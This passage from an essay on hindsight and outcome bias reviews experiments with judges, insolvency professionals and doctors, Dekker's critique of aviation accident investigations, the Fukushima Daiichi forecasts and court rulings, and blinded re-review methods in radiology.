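*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) lists several other experiments in which judges did better. Hastie and Viscusi found in 1998 that hindsight affected judges less than it affected mock jurors. In 2005, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski asked judges whether the police had had probable cause for a search, and the judges managed to ignore what the search had found. Laypeople did worse at a similar task in a 1989 study that Kamin and Rachlinski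 describe. Students and adults called for jury service were more sympathetic to a man suing the police over an illegal search when the officers had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence.

One possible reason for the judges' success is that they also rule on searches in advance, when the police apply for warrants, so they have practice deciding whether a search is justified without knowing what it will find. Few judges ever have to estimate the chance of a flood before it happens. A 2011 paper by Rachlinski and colleagues suggests a different distinction, based on the type of task. As summarized in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025), hindsight bias typically appeared when judges established facts, and less when they made rulings or passed sentence. Finding that harm was foreseeable is closer to establishing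 facts, so the reassuring results may not carry over to negligence.

Outcomes can also change what judges believe about a person's intentions. *Making sense of business failure* (Strohmaier, 2020) describes an experiment by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde in which a mayor orders a new road that harms the local environment as a side effect. Judges who read that animals would die considered the harm more intentional than judges who read that the road would disturb them only temporarily. This is closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias, since the judges were not estimating how likely the harm had been.

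### Directors of a bankrupt company

When a company fails, insolvency lawyers, trustees and accountants often investigate whether its directors are to blame. Strohmaier and colleagues ran two experiments with these professionals, both much larger than any of the studies of judges. In the first, 727 members of a European association of insolvency professionals read a case of about 400 words, and the analysis kept the 633 who spent enough time on it. Participants averaged 21 years of experience. In the case, a new chief executive presents a risky plan to rescue a struggling company. The story stopped there for half of the participants, and the other half read one more paragraph, in which the company goes bankrupt. The second experiment, with 836 people after exclusions, used a worldwide association and added a group who read that the rescue succeeded.

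Strohmaier and colleagues measured hindsight bias with participants' estimates of how likely bankruptcy had been, and used their ratings of the plan and of the executive's responsibility to test for outcome bias. Higher ratings mean a worse plan or more responsibility.

| Rating | Bias | First experiment: ending unknown | First experiment: bankrupt | Second experiment: ending unknown | Second experiment: bankrupt |
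|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of bankruptcy | Hindsight | 48.5% | 52.1% | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| How bad the plan was (scale of 11, then of 7) | Outcome | 4.83 | 6.19 | 3.63 | 4.46 |
| Legal responsibility (scale of 7) | Outcome | 2.39 | 2.82 | 3.28 | 3.32 |

The hindsight effect was small in the first experiment (*d* = 0.20) and larger in the second (*d* = 0.49), where people divided 100% among three possible endings, as Fischhoff's participants did with four. Opinions of the plan moved in both directions in both experiments. In the second, people who read that the company had recovered rated the plan's badness at only 2.53.

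The second experiment found no effect on judgments of legal responsibility, which matter most to a real director. This is probably because its method was different. The participants who didn't know the outcome first read the full bankruptcy story as a hypothetical, then said how responsible the executive would be if it happened, so both groups were picturing the same bankruptcy. Strohmaier and colleagues had also dropped a question about negligence that may have driven the earlier result. All four averages were below 4, the middle of the scale, so although knowing the outcome shifted these investigators' opinions, most of them probably leaned against holding the executive responsible even when they knew about the bankruptcy.

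Participants who believed more strongly in free will showed larger effects. In the second experiment, learning of the bankruptcy raised their estimate of its likelihood by about 12 points, compared with 3.5 for those with weaker beliefs. There was no such difference when the company recovered. Strohmaier and colleagues had expected this pattern because people who believe in free will tend to be keener on punishment. They think it suggests that a wish to blame someone increases the bias. However, their measure of that wish is indirect, because they didn't ask participants how much they wanted to punish the executive.

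### Doctors who rate other doctors

Medicine has the closest parallel to plan review, because doctors regularly examine each other's decisions after a patient has come to harm. Most experiments in this area have measured outcome bias by asking people to rate identical care that ended differently. Baron and Hershey stated the odds of harm in the heart case, but these experiments rarely do, so a lower rating may also reflect a higher estimate of the risk.

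Since 1985, American anaesthetists have studied the causes of injuries in a large collection of closed malpractice claims. According to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report in the APSF's anaesthesia safety newsletter, the project relied on independent reviewers to say whether care had been substandard, so its leaders wanted to know how biased those reviewers were. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 practising anaesthetists judged 21 cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers judged the care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Hugh and Dekker (2009), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, add that a severe injury also made the reviewers more willing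 to give a judgment at all.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, for outcome bias and hindsight bias. Each doctor read four short cases, chosen to range from excellent to poor care. The researchers randomly gave each case a bad outcome, a good outcome or no stated outcome. The doctors judged whether the care was adequate (outcome bias) and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been (hindsight bias).

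| Case and quality of care | Rated adequate: bad / no / good ending | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: bad / no / good ending |
|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | No significant difference | 8.0% / 6.6% / 7.4% |
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32.4% / 14.9% / 20.0% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% / 31% / 43% | 43.5% / 32.1% / 31.5% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62.2% / 49.2% / 38.2% |

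Because some doctors read no ending, these figures show the effects of bad and good endings separately, which the replication of the heart case by Aiyer and colleagues couldn't do. In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the difference came from the bad ending, which cut the share of doctors who found the care adequate from 84% to 44%. The good ending raised it by only four points. In the chest pain case, most of the difference came from the good ending, which raised the share from 8% to 24%. The bad ending had little room to lower it. Reviewers who know that a patient did well can therefore overlook poor care.

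The effect doesn't always occur, as the headache case shows. The care was excellent and the complication was rare, and doctors put the chance of a bad outcome at 7 or 8% whatever they had read. Plaum and colleagues think the doctors all recognised how rare the complication was. An earlier American study using the same case also found no significant difference.

Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam for outcome bias. In each of six cases, a trainee settles on one of two plausible diagnoses without considering or testing for the other. One trainee, for example, treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never thinks of a blood clot in the lung. The trainee makes the same mistake in both versions of the case, but in the good version the antibiotics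 work, and in the bad version the patient gets worse because it was a clot.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the supervisors gave an average score of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. In the Netherlands 6 is the lowest pass, so only the first average is a pass. The supervisors also wrote more criticisms per case when the patient came to harm (2.35) than when the patient recovered (1.80). Nearly all of their comments (97%) were about the trainee's reasoning, so a trainee reading them would not see that the outcome had played a part, and the supervisors may not have noticed it either. Writing the comments and then scoring the case again did not change the scores.

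Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zwaan in which doctors looked for errors in the reasoning behind an ambiguous case. They found twice as many when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong as when it was right, although the reasoning was identical. This is more worrying for plan review than a lower grade would be, because a reviewer who counts more defects in a failed plan than in a successful one may be measuring the effect of knowing the outcome.

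### From short cases to full files

All of these experiments are much simpler than a real review, and the differences could make the bias smaller in practice. The insolvency professionals in the first Leiden experiment typically spent about three minutes on the case, whereas an investigation can take months. Real investigators also have letters and minutes that show what people were thinking at the time, and they hear from an opposing side that argues the harm was hard to foresee. They may also have to defend their conclusions on appeal.

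A full file could also make the effect of knowing the outcome larger. Everyone reads every line of a 400-word case, whether or not they know the outcome. In a 2,000-page file, investigators who know the outcome know which ten pages to read closely, and those pages will contain whatever warnings there were. The Duluth recording, with six witnesses and half an hour of evidence, is the longest of these cases, and knowing the outcome made a large difference there. This is weak support for either view, because the participants were students and heard the evidence in an order someone else had chosen.

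Mock trials also don't reflect how most disputes end. Hugh and Dekker report that in Australia, more than 90% of malpractice claims end in a confidential settlement or with the claimant dropping the case. Insurers and lawyers mainly make these decisions, and they rely on reports by medical experts. In New South Wales, a doctor has a defence if other professionals widely accepted his conduct as competent at the time, and experts also tell the court whether they did. Experiments in which doctors rate other doctors are therefore closer to how most claims are resolved than experiments with jurors.

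Outside the laboratory, nobody can rerun a case with the outcome removed, so a claim of hindsight bias is easy to make but hard to test. Bigus and Georgiou cite the 2020 collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, after allegations of €3.2 billion in accounting fraud. The European markets regulator criticised the German bodies that should have responded to early warnings, and one of them replied that hindsight bias had distorted the findings. It may have been right, but the *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. To judge whether it was right, we would need to know how many other companies had attracted similar questions and turned out to be sound.

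Real reviews also start from a skewed sample. Plaum and colleagues point out that hospitals are more likely to investigate cases that ended badly, so they miss poor care that happened to end well. Similarly, an organisation that reviews only its failed plans misses the plans that had the same flaw but succeeded.

### Care that costs more than it is worth

People who expect to be judged in hindsight may act differently beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski expected potential defendants to spend more on precautions than the Hand formula would justify. Bigus and Georgiou modeled this mathematically for an auditor whose client's investors may sue if a clean report turns out to be wrong.

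In the model, an auditor who spends *x* on an audit misses a bad investment with probability 1/(1 + *x*). Suppose the investment has a 20% chance of being bad, and investors lose 500 if it is bad and the auditor misses it (all amounts are in thousands of euros). The expected loss is then 0.2 × 500/(1 + *x*), or 100/(1 + *x*). The sum of the audit cost and the expected loss is lowest when the auditor spends 9, which leaves an expected loss of 10 and a total of 19. The law sets the standard of care at this efficient level, so an unbiased judge would find that an auditor who spent 9 owes nothing.

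A judge with hindsight bias overestimates how probable the loss was, and therefore underestimates how much work the auditor did. If the judge deducts 4 from what the auditor actually spent, the auditor has to spend 13 to appear to have spent 9 and avoid a finding of negligence. He will do so, because if he spent only 9, the judge would find him negligent and he would pay another 10 in expected damages. The additional 4 costs more than the extra protection is worth to investors, and it raises the auditor's fee.

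If the judge deducts 12, safety costs 21, more than 19. The auditor then goes back to spending 9 and pays damages when he misses something. He therefore takes excessive care only when the bias is mild. Bigus and Georgiou conclude that training judges could do harm if it reduced their bias without eliminating it. In this example, reducing the deduction from 12 to 4 would raise the auditor's spending from 9 to 13. A cap on damages doesn't restore the efficient level either. Where courts can't award punitive damages, Bigus and Georgiou recommend raising the legal standard so high that auditors stop trying to meet it. With a standard of 16 and a deduction of 4, safety would cost 20, and the auditor would again choose 9.

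The case of strong bias looks less realistic than the case of mild bias. The auditor gives up only when the deduction reaches 10, which is more than the 9 that an efficient auditor spends. In the basic model, the turning point is always above the efficient amount, so a judge would have to count a reasonable audit as a negative amount of work. Excessive care is therefore the more plausible prediction, and less biased judges would usually be an improvement. Bigus and Georgiou have no data on how real auditors behave. In their basic model, auditors also know how biased the judge will be, though the two researchers say that knowing the range of bias among judges would lead to similar results. Hugh and Dekker do blame the growth in malpractice claims for an increase in "defensive medicine", care that protects the doctor more than the patient.

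An auditor in the model can protect himself only by doing more work, which at least catches some additional errors. A plan reviewer can protect himself more easily by objecting to everything. Nobody could then accuse him of missing anything, but his false-alarm rate would approach 100%, and planners would soon stop reading his comments.

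## How accident investigations make warnings look clearer than they were

Accident investigators choose evidence from recordings, manuals, emails and interviews, already knowing the outcome. That knowledge can affect which evidence they include in their report and how much weight they give it. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, described how this happens, mostly with examples from aviation.

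### Working backwards from the crash

Dekker's main example is American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. It had left Miami almost two hours late. The Colombian investigators wrote that the crew's errors began when they accepted a controller's offer of a different runway, and attributed that decision to haste. At 21:26 the captain asked the first officer to keep the speed up in the descent. More than ten minutes later, he asked the first officer about landing straight in on runway 19. The first officer agreed, adding that they would "have to scramble to get down".

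Dekker objects that the investigators took these remarks from more than half an hour of flying, during which the crew said and did a great deal else, and that each remark had its own reason. An investigator supplies the theme of "hurry" afterwards, because it connects the late departure to the crash, and then searches the recording for more of it. Dekker calls the result a set of tautologies, which seems too strong, since "scramble" is hard to read any other way and the crew may have been hurrying. But to show that haste caused the crash, an investigator would also have to listen to recordings of late flights that landed safely, whose crews presumably say similar things.

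Investigators who trace events back from a crash also keep finding moments when a different action would have prevented it. After USAir Flight 1016 crashed at Charlotte in 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board wrote that the aircraft could have survived the windshear, a sudden change in the wind, if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that this reasoning helps people design countermeasures, but it doesn't explain why the crew acted as they did. Listing such moments also makes a situation with many possible courses of action look like a series of simple choices that people got wrong every time. In the invented backup case, the reviewer could have asked which scheduler the company used, which time zone it was set to, and whether 02:30 exists every night. The critic counts these as three missed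 chances, but nothing on the page the reviewer was reading in November marked them as places to stop.

Investigators then compare people's actions with the rules. The Cali report noted that one pilot violated procedures by making a computer entry without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval. Dekker responds that investigators who search an organisation's records can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke, and that people also depart from procedures on flights that end well. If no written rule fits, investigators can still judge people against "good airmanship".

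After the Cali crash, Boeing listed cues that would have shown the crew they were turning left, including a curved path on the map display and about 16 degrees of bank. But the map would have shown the curve only "if selected". Dekker distinguishes data that were physically available from data the crew could have noticed while doing everything else the approach required. A list of cues compiled afterwards leaves out the other readings that competed for the crew's attention.

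By this stage, reviewers have moved from "they could have" to "they should have". Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe three assumptions that help reviewers make this change, and all three fit the backup case. Reviewers assume that people can recall anything they know whenever it matters, such as the fact that the clocks change. They assume that people who had the information, such as documentation one click away, must have seen what it meant. And they assume that the goal that turned out to be critical, in this case running the backup, was obviously critical at the time. If the mistake still seems baffling, reviewers tend to conclude that the people involved didn't try hard enough.

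### One patient with three endings

Dekker's evidence comes from finished reports, so it can't show what the same investigators would have written if the flight had landed safely. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to that comparison. Focus groups of doctors in north-west England and north Wales all discussed the same psychiatric case, based on one from NHS England's published homicide investigations. Halfway through, the facilitators told each group one of three endings: the patient died by suicide, the patient killed someone, or nothing bad happened.

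The doctors kept the treatment plans they had favoured but changed their reading of the case. Those who learned of a homicide picked out passages about danger to others that they had given less attention before. Those who learned of a suicide said they had been too sensitive to danger to others. Those who heard that nothing had happened thought much better of the patient's original management plan.

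This looks like the regrouping of evidence that Dekker describes, observed as it happened. However, the study is a conference abstract with preliminary results from a sample of only ten, and no group continued without hearing an ending. Talking for longer might account for some of the change, but it wouldn't easily explain why different endings drew attention to different passages.

There is very little direct experimental evidence on accident investigators. Woods and Cook remarked that data on how people in an industry react to its failures were limited. Bunn (2020), in *Making Sure Investigators Get It Right*, still found that investigators' own weaknesses had attracted less attention than those of the people they investigate. Bunn's consultancy screened 186 cognitive biases and rated 25 of them, including hindsight bias and outcome bias, as highly relevant to investigations. These ratings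 are informed opinion, checked by four experienced investigators, and nobody measured the biases in an actual investigation. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, note that safety experts often cite hindsight bias as an obstacle in accident investigations. They searched for studies of how it affects people's reflection on past events and found only one relevant experiment, on nurses.

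The claim that accident investigators are biased in this way therefore relies mainly on experiments with other professionals, such as insolvency specialists and doctors. The inference is reasonable, but no one can say how large the effect is among investigators.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Investigators of a disaster can usually find somebody who warned of it. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States had many warnings and could read top-secret Japanese codes. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, explained the surprise by separating signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of other information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Wohlstetter wrote that relevant signals are much easier to sort from irrelevant ones after the event, when everybody knows which disaster they pointed to, because beforehand a signal is obscure and has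 several conflicting meanings.

Most accident reports omit the total number of equally strong warnings that people had given, including those that came to nothing. Suppose an engineering firm carries out 1,000 plans in ten years. Its reviewers write memos against 200 of them, each warning of a particular serious failure in equally strong terms. Twenty plans fail. Twelve of them fail in the way a memo had described, and the other eight had no memo.

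| | Plan failed | Plan did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo warned of a serious failure | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| No memo | 8 | 792 | 800 |

Only 6% of the reviewers' warning memos came true, but an investigator who studies just the 20 failures finds that reviewers had warned of 12 of them, and concludes that managers ignored clear warnings. The memos were still useful, since a plan with a memo had a 6% risk of failure, compared with 1% for a plan without one. A 6% risk would probably justify another day of testing, and under the Hand formula it justifies any reliable precaution that costs less than 6% of the loss, but it may not justify cancelling the plan. If the reviewers had written only 15 memos and 12 had come true, the investigator would be right to call the warnings clear.

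The count is harder in practice. When somebody repairs a plan because of a memo, the failure doesn't happen, so the memo will look like a false alarm unless the firm counts repaired plans separately. Somebody also has to decide which memos were equally strong, and people who know which warnings came true will probably find those more forceful. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should therefore do the sorting.

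Woods and Cook describe an early case in which researchers looked beyond the accidents. In 1947, investigators blamed pilots for military crashes because other pilots could fly the same aircraft and the necessary data had been visible. Fitts and Jones studied pilots at work and found that they misread instruments or operated the wrong control relatively often, especially when busy, and often corrected the mistake before it did any harm. The mistakes that investigators had treated as signs of a bad pilot were common among pilots who never crashed, and researchers could trace them to the design of the cockpit.

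People who blame the system for an accident also need to consider how frequent the warnings were, not just how many there were. Dekker criticises the inquiry into a military helicopter crash that killed 29 people in Scotland in 1994. The inquiry blamed the two pilots, a finding that the British government withdrew in 2011, and Dekker complains that nobody seriously examined 160 reported cases of helicopter controls moving without a command. The reports deserved examination, but 160 cases in a thousand flights would be a much clearer warning than 160 in a million, and Dekker doesn't give the number of flights.

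### Fukushima Daiichi: the forecast and the estimate

The best-documented dispute about whether a disaster was foreseeable concerns the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stand 10 metres above a reference sea level. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's (2022) judgment on the government's liability, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake on 11 March 2011 sent a tsunami over almost the entire site of those units. The water was up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings and disabled the emergency power systems. Three reactors overheated, hydrogen exploded, and a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

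In July 2002, a government committee of officials and experts published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, which runs offshore past Fukushima. The committee concluded that an earthquake like the one that caused the 1896 Sanriku tsunami could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso. It estimated the probability of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole area. For the waters off Fukushima, the figure was 6%, according to CNIC's *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*, an account by a campaign group critical of nuclear power.

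In September 2006, regulators told TEPCO and other operators to recheck their existing plants against a new safety guide, which also covered tsunamis. A TEPCO affiliate took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the sea off Fukushima and varied its conditions to find the highest wave. Around April 2008 it reported a height of 15.707 metres. TEPCO studied possible defences, then decided to build none immediately and to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the 2002 assessment.

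The estimate matched the actual tsunami's height of about 15 metres partly by coincidence, but the match makes it look as if TEPCO ignored an almost perfect prediction. The engineers had assumed an earthquake with a tsunami magnitude of 8.2, but the actual magnitude was 9.1, the largest ever recorded in Japan. They calculated that the wave would rise above the site only from the southeast and leave at most 2.6 metres of water near the main buildings. The real wave also came over the east side, where they had expected it to stay below 10 metres.

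An account that goes from the 2002 assessment to the 2008 estimate to the 2011 wave also leaves out documents that gave reasons to doubt the warnings. The Tokyo High Court collected many of them in its June 2025 judgment on TEPCO's directors. Before the 2002 assessment came out, disaster-prevention officials in the Cabinet Office objected that it relied on very little data and could hardly justify large investments. They would have preferred to stop its publication, and they got a warning about its limits added to the preface.

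In March 2003, the committee's parent body graded the reliality of its own forecasts from A (high) to D (low). The grades covered 18 expected earthquakes, which were part of the full set of warnings planners had at the time. The forecast of a tsunami earthquake along the trench got a C for location, meaning "rather low", and a C for probability. Five of the 18 forecasts got a C for location, the lowest grade given, and seven got a C or a D for probability. A planner who treated the tsunami earthquake forecast as decisive would therefore have had to take several other doubtful forecasts equally seriously.

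The risk also looks lower without knowledge of the outcome. If it was the same every year, as the committee assumed, even someone who fully believed the 6% figure would have put the chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima between July 2002 and March 2011 at just under 2%, and the chance over another 20 years of operation at about 4%. That isn't a small risk for a nuclear plant, but it did not make it certain that a wave was coming. In December 2004, another TEPCO analysis put the chance of a 10-metre wave at Unit 4 slightly below 1 in 100,000 per year, though the High Court noted that the method behind that figure was not yet ready for practical use.

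### Two meetings in 2008

The High Court's account of two TEPCO meetings illustrates Dekker's distinction between available and noticeable information. At one of them, on 16 February 2008, senior managers including the president spent two and a half hours on four topics. One set of slides, printed four to a page on five large sheets, included a proposal to raise the expected tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi from 5.5 to at least 7.7 metres and, on the next slide, a suggestion to study waterproof pumps and better door seals. The minutes record no discussion of tsunamis. The executives later denied that anyone had explained those slides. The judges did not believe them, but also rejected a manager's statement to prosecutors that the meeting had approved the plan. They concluded that the executives had received a preliminary notice and decided nothing.

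The meeting of 10 June 2008 would be much harder for anyone to overlook. TEPCO's civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining the 15.707-metre estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and everyone who hadn't heard the number before was astonished. TEPCO would have needed a wall about 10 metres high on top of the 10-metre ground to keep the water out with a wall alone. The engineers argued that TEPCO could not ignore the 2002 assessment in the safety recheck, partly because experts who would examine the recheck supported the assessment.

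The same engineers gave Muto reasons for doubt. Their spokesman told him there was no seismological basis for moving the 1896 earthquake to Fukushima, and that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its view, though scientists couldn't rule that view out. In a 2004 survey, earthquake experts had on average given 60% weight to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 40% to the view that they could not happen off Fukushima. Two other nuclear operators were planning measures based on the assessment, while a third was seeking expert support for leaving it out. Muto asked for more details, including the permits a breakwater would need. In July he decided to refer the question to the civil engineers' society.

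### The same record in different courts

In a parliamentary inquiry's July 2012 report, chairman Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima nuclear disaster man-made and wrote that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. An inquiry can reach that conclusion without applying a particular legal standard, but the courts had to apply one, and which one depended on who was suing or prosecuting whom.

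| Ruling | What the other side had to show | Was a tsunami above the 10-metre site foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, 30 September 2020 | The minister wrongly failed to order precautions, and this caused residents' losses | Yes, by the end of 2002 |
| Tokyo High Court, 21 January 2021 | The same | No |
| Supreme Court, 17 June 2022 | The same | Left open, because residents had not shown that an order would have prevented the accident |
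| Tokyo District Court, 13 July 2022 | Directors breached their duty of care to TEPCO, and this caused its losses | Yes |
| Supreme Court, 5 March 2025 | Executives committed criminal negligence, beyond reasonable doubt | Not proven |
| Tokyo High Court, 6 June 2025 | The same as in July 2022 | Not clearly enough to create a duty to act |

The criminal standard was the most demanding. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges, and a citizens' review panel forced the trial. *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (Maeda, 2023), a criminal-law professor's commentary on the appeal, calls the case borderline. The lawyers acting as prosecutors didn't prove that TEPCO could have finished a seawall or other defences before March 2011, so the only precaution left was to shut the plant down (Supreme Court of Japan, 2025). Judges therefore required enough foreseeability to justify a shutdown, which meant information showing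 a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres. The trial court acquitted the executives in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023. The Supreme Court considered only whether the High Court's reasoning was unreasonable and found that it was not, citing the assessment's weak support, its low reliability grade, and evidence that nuclear regulators and local governments had not fully adopted it.

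In the shareholders' case, the plaintiffs did not have to prove their claims beyond reasonable doubt. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the Tokyo District Court held that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading experts had compiled it. The court also held that nuclear operators must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. It found it highly probable that four of the directors could have avoided the accident by ordering defences promptly, and told them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then about $95 billion. A fifth director had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it may have been too late to help.

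The Tokyo High Court reversed that award in June 2025. It replaced the lower court's passage on the directors' duty with one that weighs the enormous harm of a nuclear accident against the company's duty to supply electricity. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the judges found the tsunami unforeseeable.

The standard of proof can explain why the same executives were liable in 2022 and not guilty in 2025, but not why the Sendai and Tokyo High Courts disagreed about the government. Both had to decide whether officials could have foreseen the tsunami from the 2002 assessment. The Tokyo judges gave more weight to its conflict with a method the civil engineers' society had published earlier that year, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Denies State Responsibility over N-Disaster* (2021). Two courts also disagreed about the same dispute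 in the shareholders' case, although the High Court's new wording of the duty may explain some of the difference.

The split between the courts can't be used to measure hindsight bias, because every judge knew about the tsunami and the bias would have pushed all of them towards finding it foreseeable. Perhaps some judges resisted the bias better than others, or they disagreed about how much a doubtful official forecast should count when the possible harm is so great. To find out, researchers would need blinded reviewers to reassess the file as it stood on 10 March 2011.

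### When hindsight bias becomes an excuse

Some people do foresee failures and report them. Even then, those responsible can claim that the failure only looks foreseeable in hindsight, and if investigators always accept that claim, they will never find a reviewer careless. Dekker's approach has this weakness because it starts from the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. This principle helps investigators find causes, but it doesn't separate careful people from careless ones, since a reviewer who ticks every box without reading the plan is also doing what makes sense to him.

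Evidence from before the failure can separate them. Suppose a colleague at the furniture company had written to the reviewer in January to ask what would happen to the 02:30 job when the clocks changed. The dated message would prove that at least one person thought of the problem, though it may have been one of fifty questions the reviewer received that month. The message would be stronger evidence if the colleague had also asked for a test and the reviewer had refused. If the reviewer could have settled the question by reading one page of documentation, the check was worth making despite the other questions, because it would have taken two minutes, even though most such worries come to nothing.

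At Fukushima, the engineers' presentation of June 2008 is a dated record of their objection, and the plans of the two other operators are evidence that competent people took the forecast seriously at the time. The evidence of a refused request is weaker, because Muto did not approve the defences the engineers had studied but sent the disputed question to a professional body. The courts in the criminal case accepted that he could reasonably have thought the estimate didn't call for immediate construction.

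The strongest criticism of TEPCO is that it was slow to report the 2008 estimate to the government, a step that would have cost much less than a seawall. In an opinion attached to the 2025 acquittal, Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the verdict on the charge as the prosecution had framed it, but added that TEPCO had a duty to report the estimate promptly, since regulators had told it in 2006 to recheck the plant and report the results. TEPCO reported the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami and more than two years and ten months after receiving it.

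Kusano thought that a prompt report might have prevented the disaster. The government could then have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against a wave of that size. Each reactor had to stop for an inspection at least every 13 months and could not have passed until the defences were complete, so all of the reactors on the 10-metre site might have been shut down by March 2011. Kusano cautioned that the government might not have issued the order. This is the kind of reasoning Dekker warns about, since it depends on several people each making the right decision at the right time.

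TEPCO would have owed the regulator the result even if the estimate had been wrong or the wave had not come for a thousand years. Hindsight bias is a serious defence for executives accused of failing to expect the wave of 11 March, but a poor one against Kusano's criticism, because he could have made it the day before.

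## Measuring what reviewers could have caught without knowing the outcome

A blinded re-review, in which new reviewers assess the same work without knowing the outcome, can partly test how foreseeable a failure was. If hardly any of them name the flaw, it makes little sense to blame the original reviewer, and replacing that person would probably not help much.

Radiologists have run such experiments since at least the early 1990s. When a woman learns she has breast cancer, her mammogram (breast X-ray) from two years earlier is usually still archived exactly as the first radiologist saw it. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that doctors in most other specialties have much less opportunity to revisit their earlier decisions.

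### How to run a blinded re-review

To judge whether its reviewer was careless, the furniture company needs the backup plan as he received it in November, with any attachments and remarks from the plan's author, because the flaw may have entered the plan after the review. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe the same difficulty in medicine. A patient with a cough and a slight fever is diagnosed with flu, and two days later another doctor finds pneumonia on an X-ray. The first doctor may have missed the signs, or there may have been none yet. Similarly, if the company moved its database in January from a machine on universal time to one on local time, the plan was sound when the reviewer approved it.

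Someone then has to remove every trace of the outcome, such as a file name with "incident" in it or a highlighted line, because small cues can strongly affect a reviewer's judgment. The University of Washington (1996) reported an experiment in which ten radiologists read the same mammograms more than once. When five of the cases came back with a deliberately false patient history, an average of four of the ten radiologists changed their earlier diagnosis, and one changed the advice on whether to take a biopsy.

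Byrne, Toarta and colleagues (2018), in *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, worried about a similar problem in research on patients with chest pain. Part of the HEART score rates how strongly a patient's story suggests a heart problem, and someone who scores old charts knowing which patients had heart attacks may rate those patients' stories higher. Byrne and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but they planned to exclude retrospective studies unless the scorers clearly had not known the outcome.

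The file given to new reviewers should include everything the original reviewer knew in November. Brady lists an experiment in which five radiologists read the same X-rays twice, five months apart. Their average accuracy was 77% without information about the patient and 80% with it, so removing too much information from the file could make the new reviewers look slightly worse than the original one.

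The new reviewers read the failed plans mixed with sound ones. If they saw only failures, they would soon assume that every plan had a fatal flaw and keep looking until they found something. The sound plans should be similar in length, date and type, or reviewers may learn to recognise the failures by features unrelated to the flaws. Someone also has to check that the sound plans are sound, because a flawed plan can succeed by luck. Another company may have run its backup at 02:30 without trouble only because its disk survived the spring, and an objection to that schedule would not be a false alarm.

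The new reviewers need the original task of checking the whole plan in two hours, with no hint about schedules. They also need the draft that still had the disk space and encryption problems. Brady cites a classification of 1,269 radiology errors, in which 22% occurred because the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. The November reviewer may have missed the schedule for the same reason, and using the corrected version would make the new reviewers' task easier.

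Before learning anything about the outcome, each reviewer writes down the flaws they find and how serious they are. "This job won't run when the clocks change" counts as a detection, but general unease about the plan does not. "Check the time settings" is borderline, and the company should decide how to treat such answers before seeing them, because a judge who knows the flaw will tend to read it into vague remarks. The company then counts equally strong objections to the sound plans.

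### Cancers that were visible on earlier scans

Many cancers turn out to be visible on scans that radiologists had passed as clear. Brady lists a 1983 study by Muhm and colleagues of lung cancers that doctors found by X-ray screening. In retrospect, 90% were visible on earlier X-rays, in one case 53 months earlier. Two other studies on Brady's list give miss rates of 40% and 19%. The figures are hard to compare, partly because "visible in retrospect" is a much weaker standard than "missed". Someone who knows where a tumour is can find a mark that would not have justified further tests.

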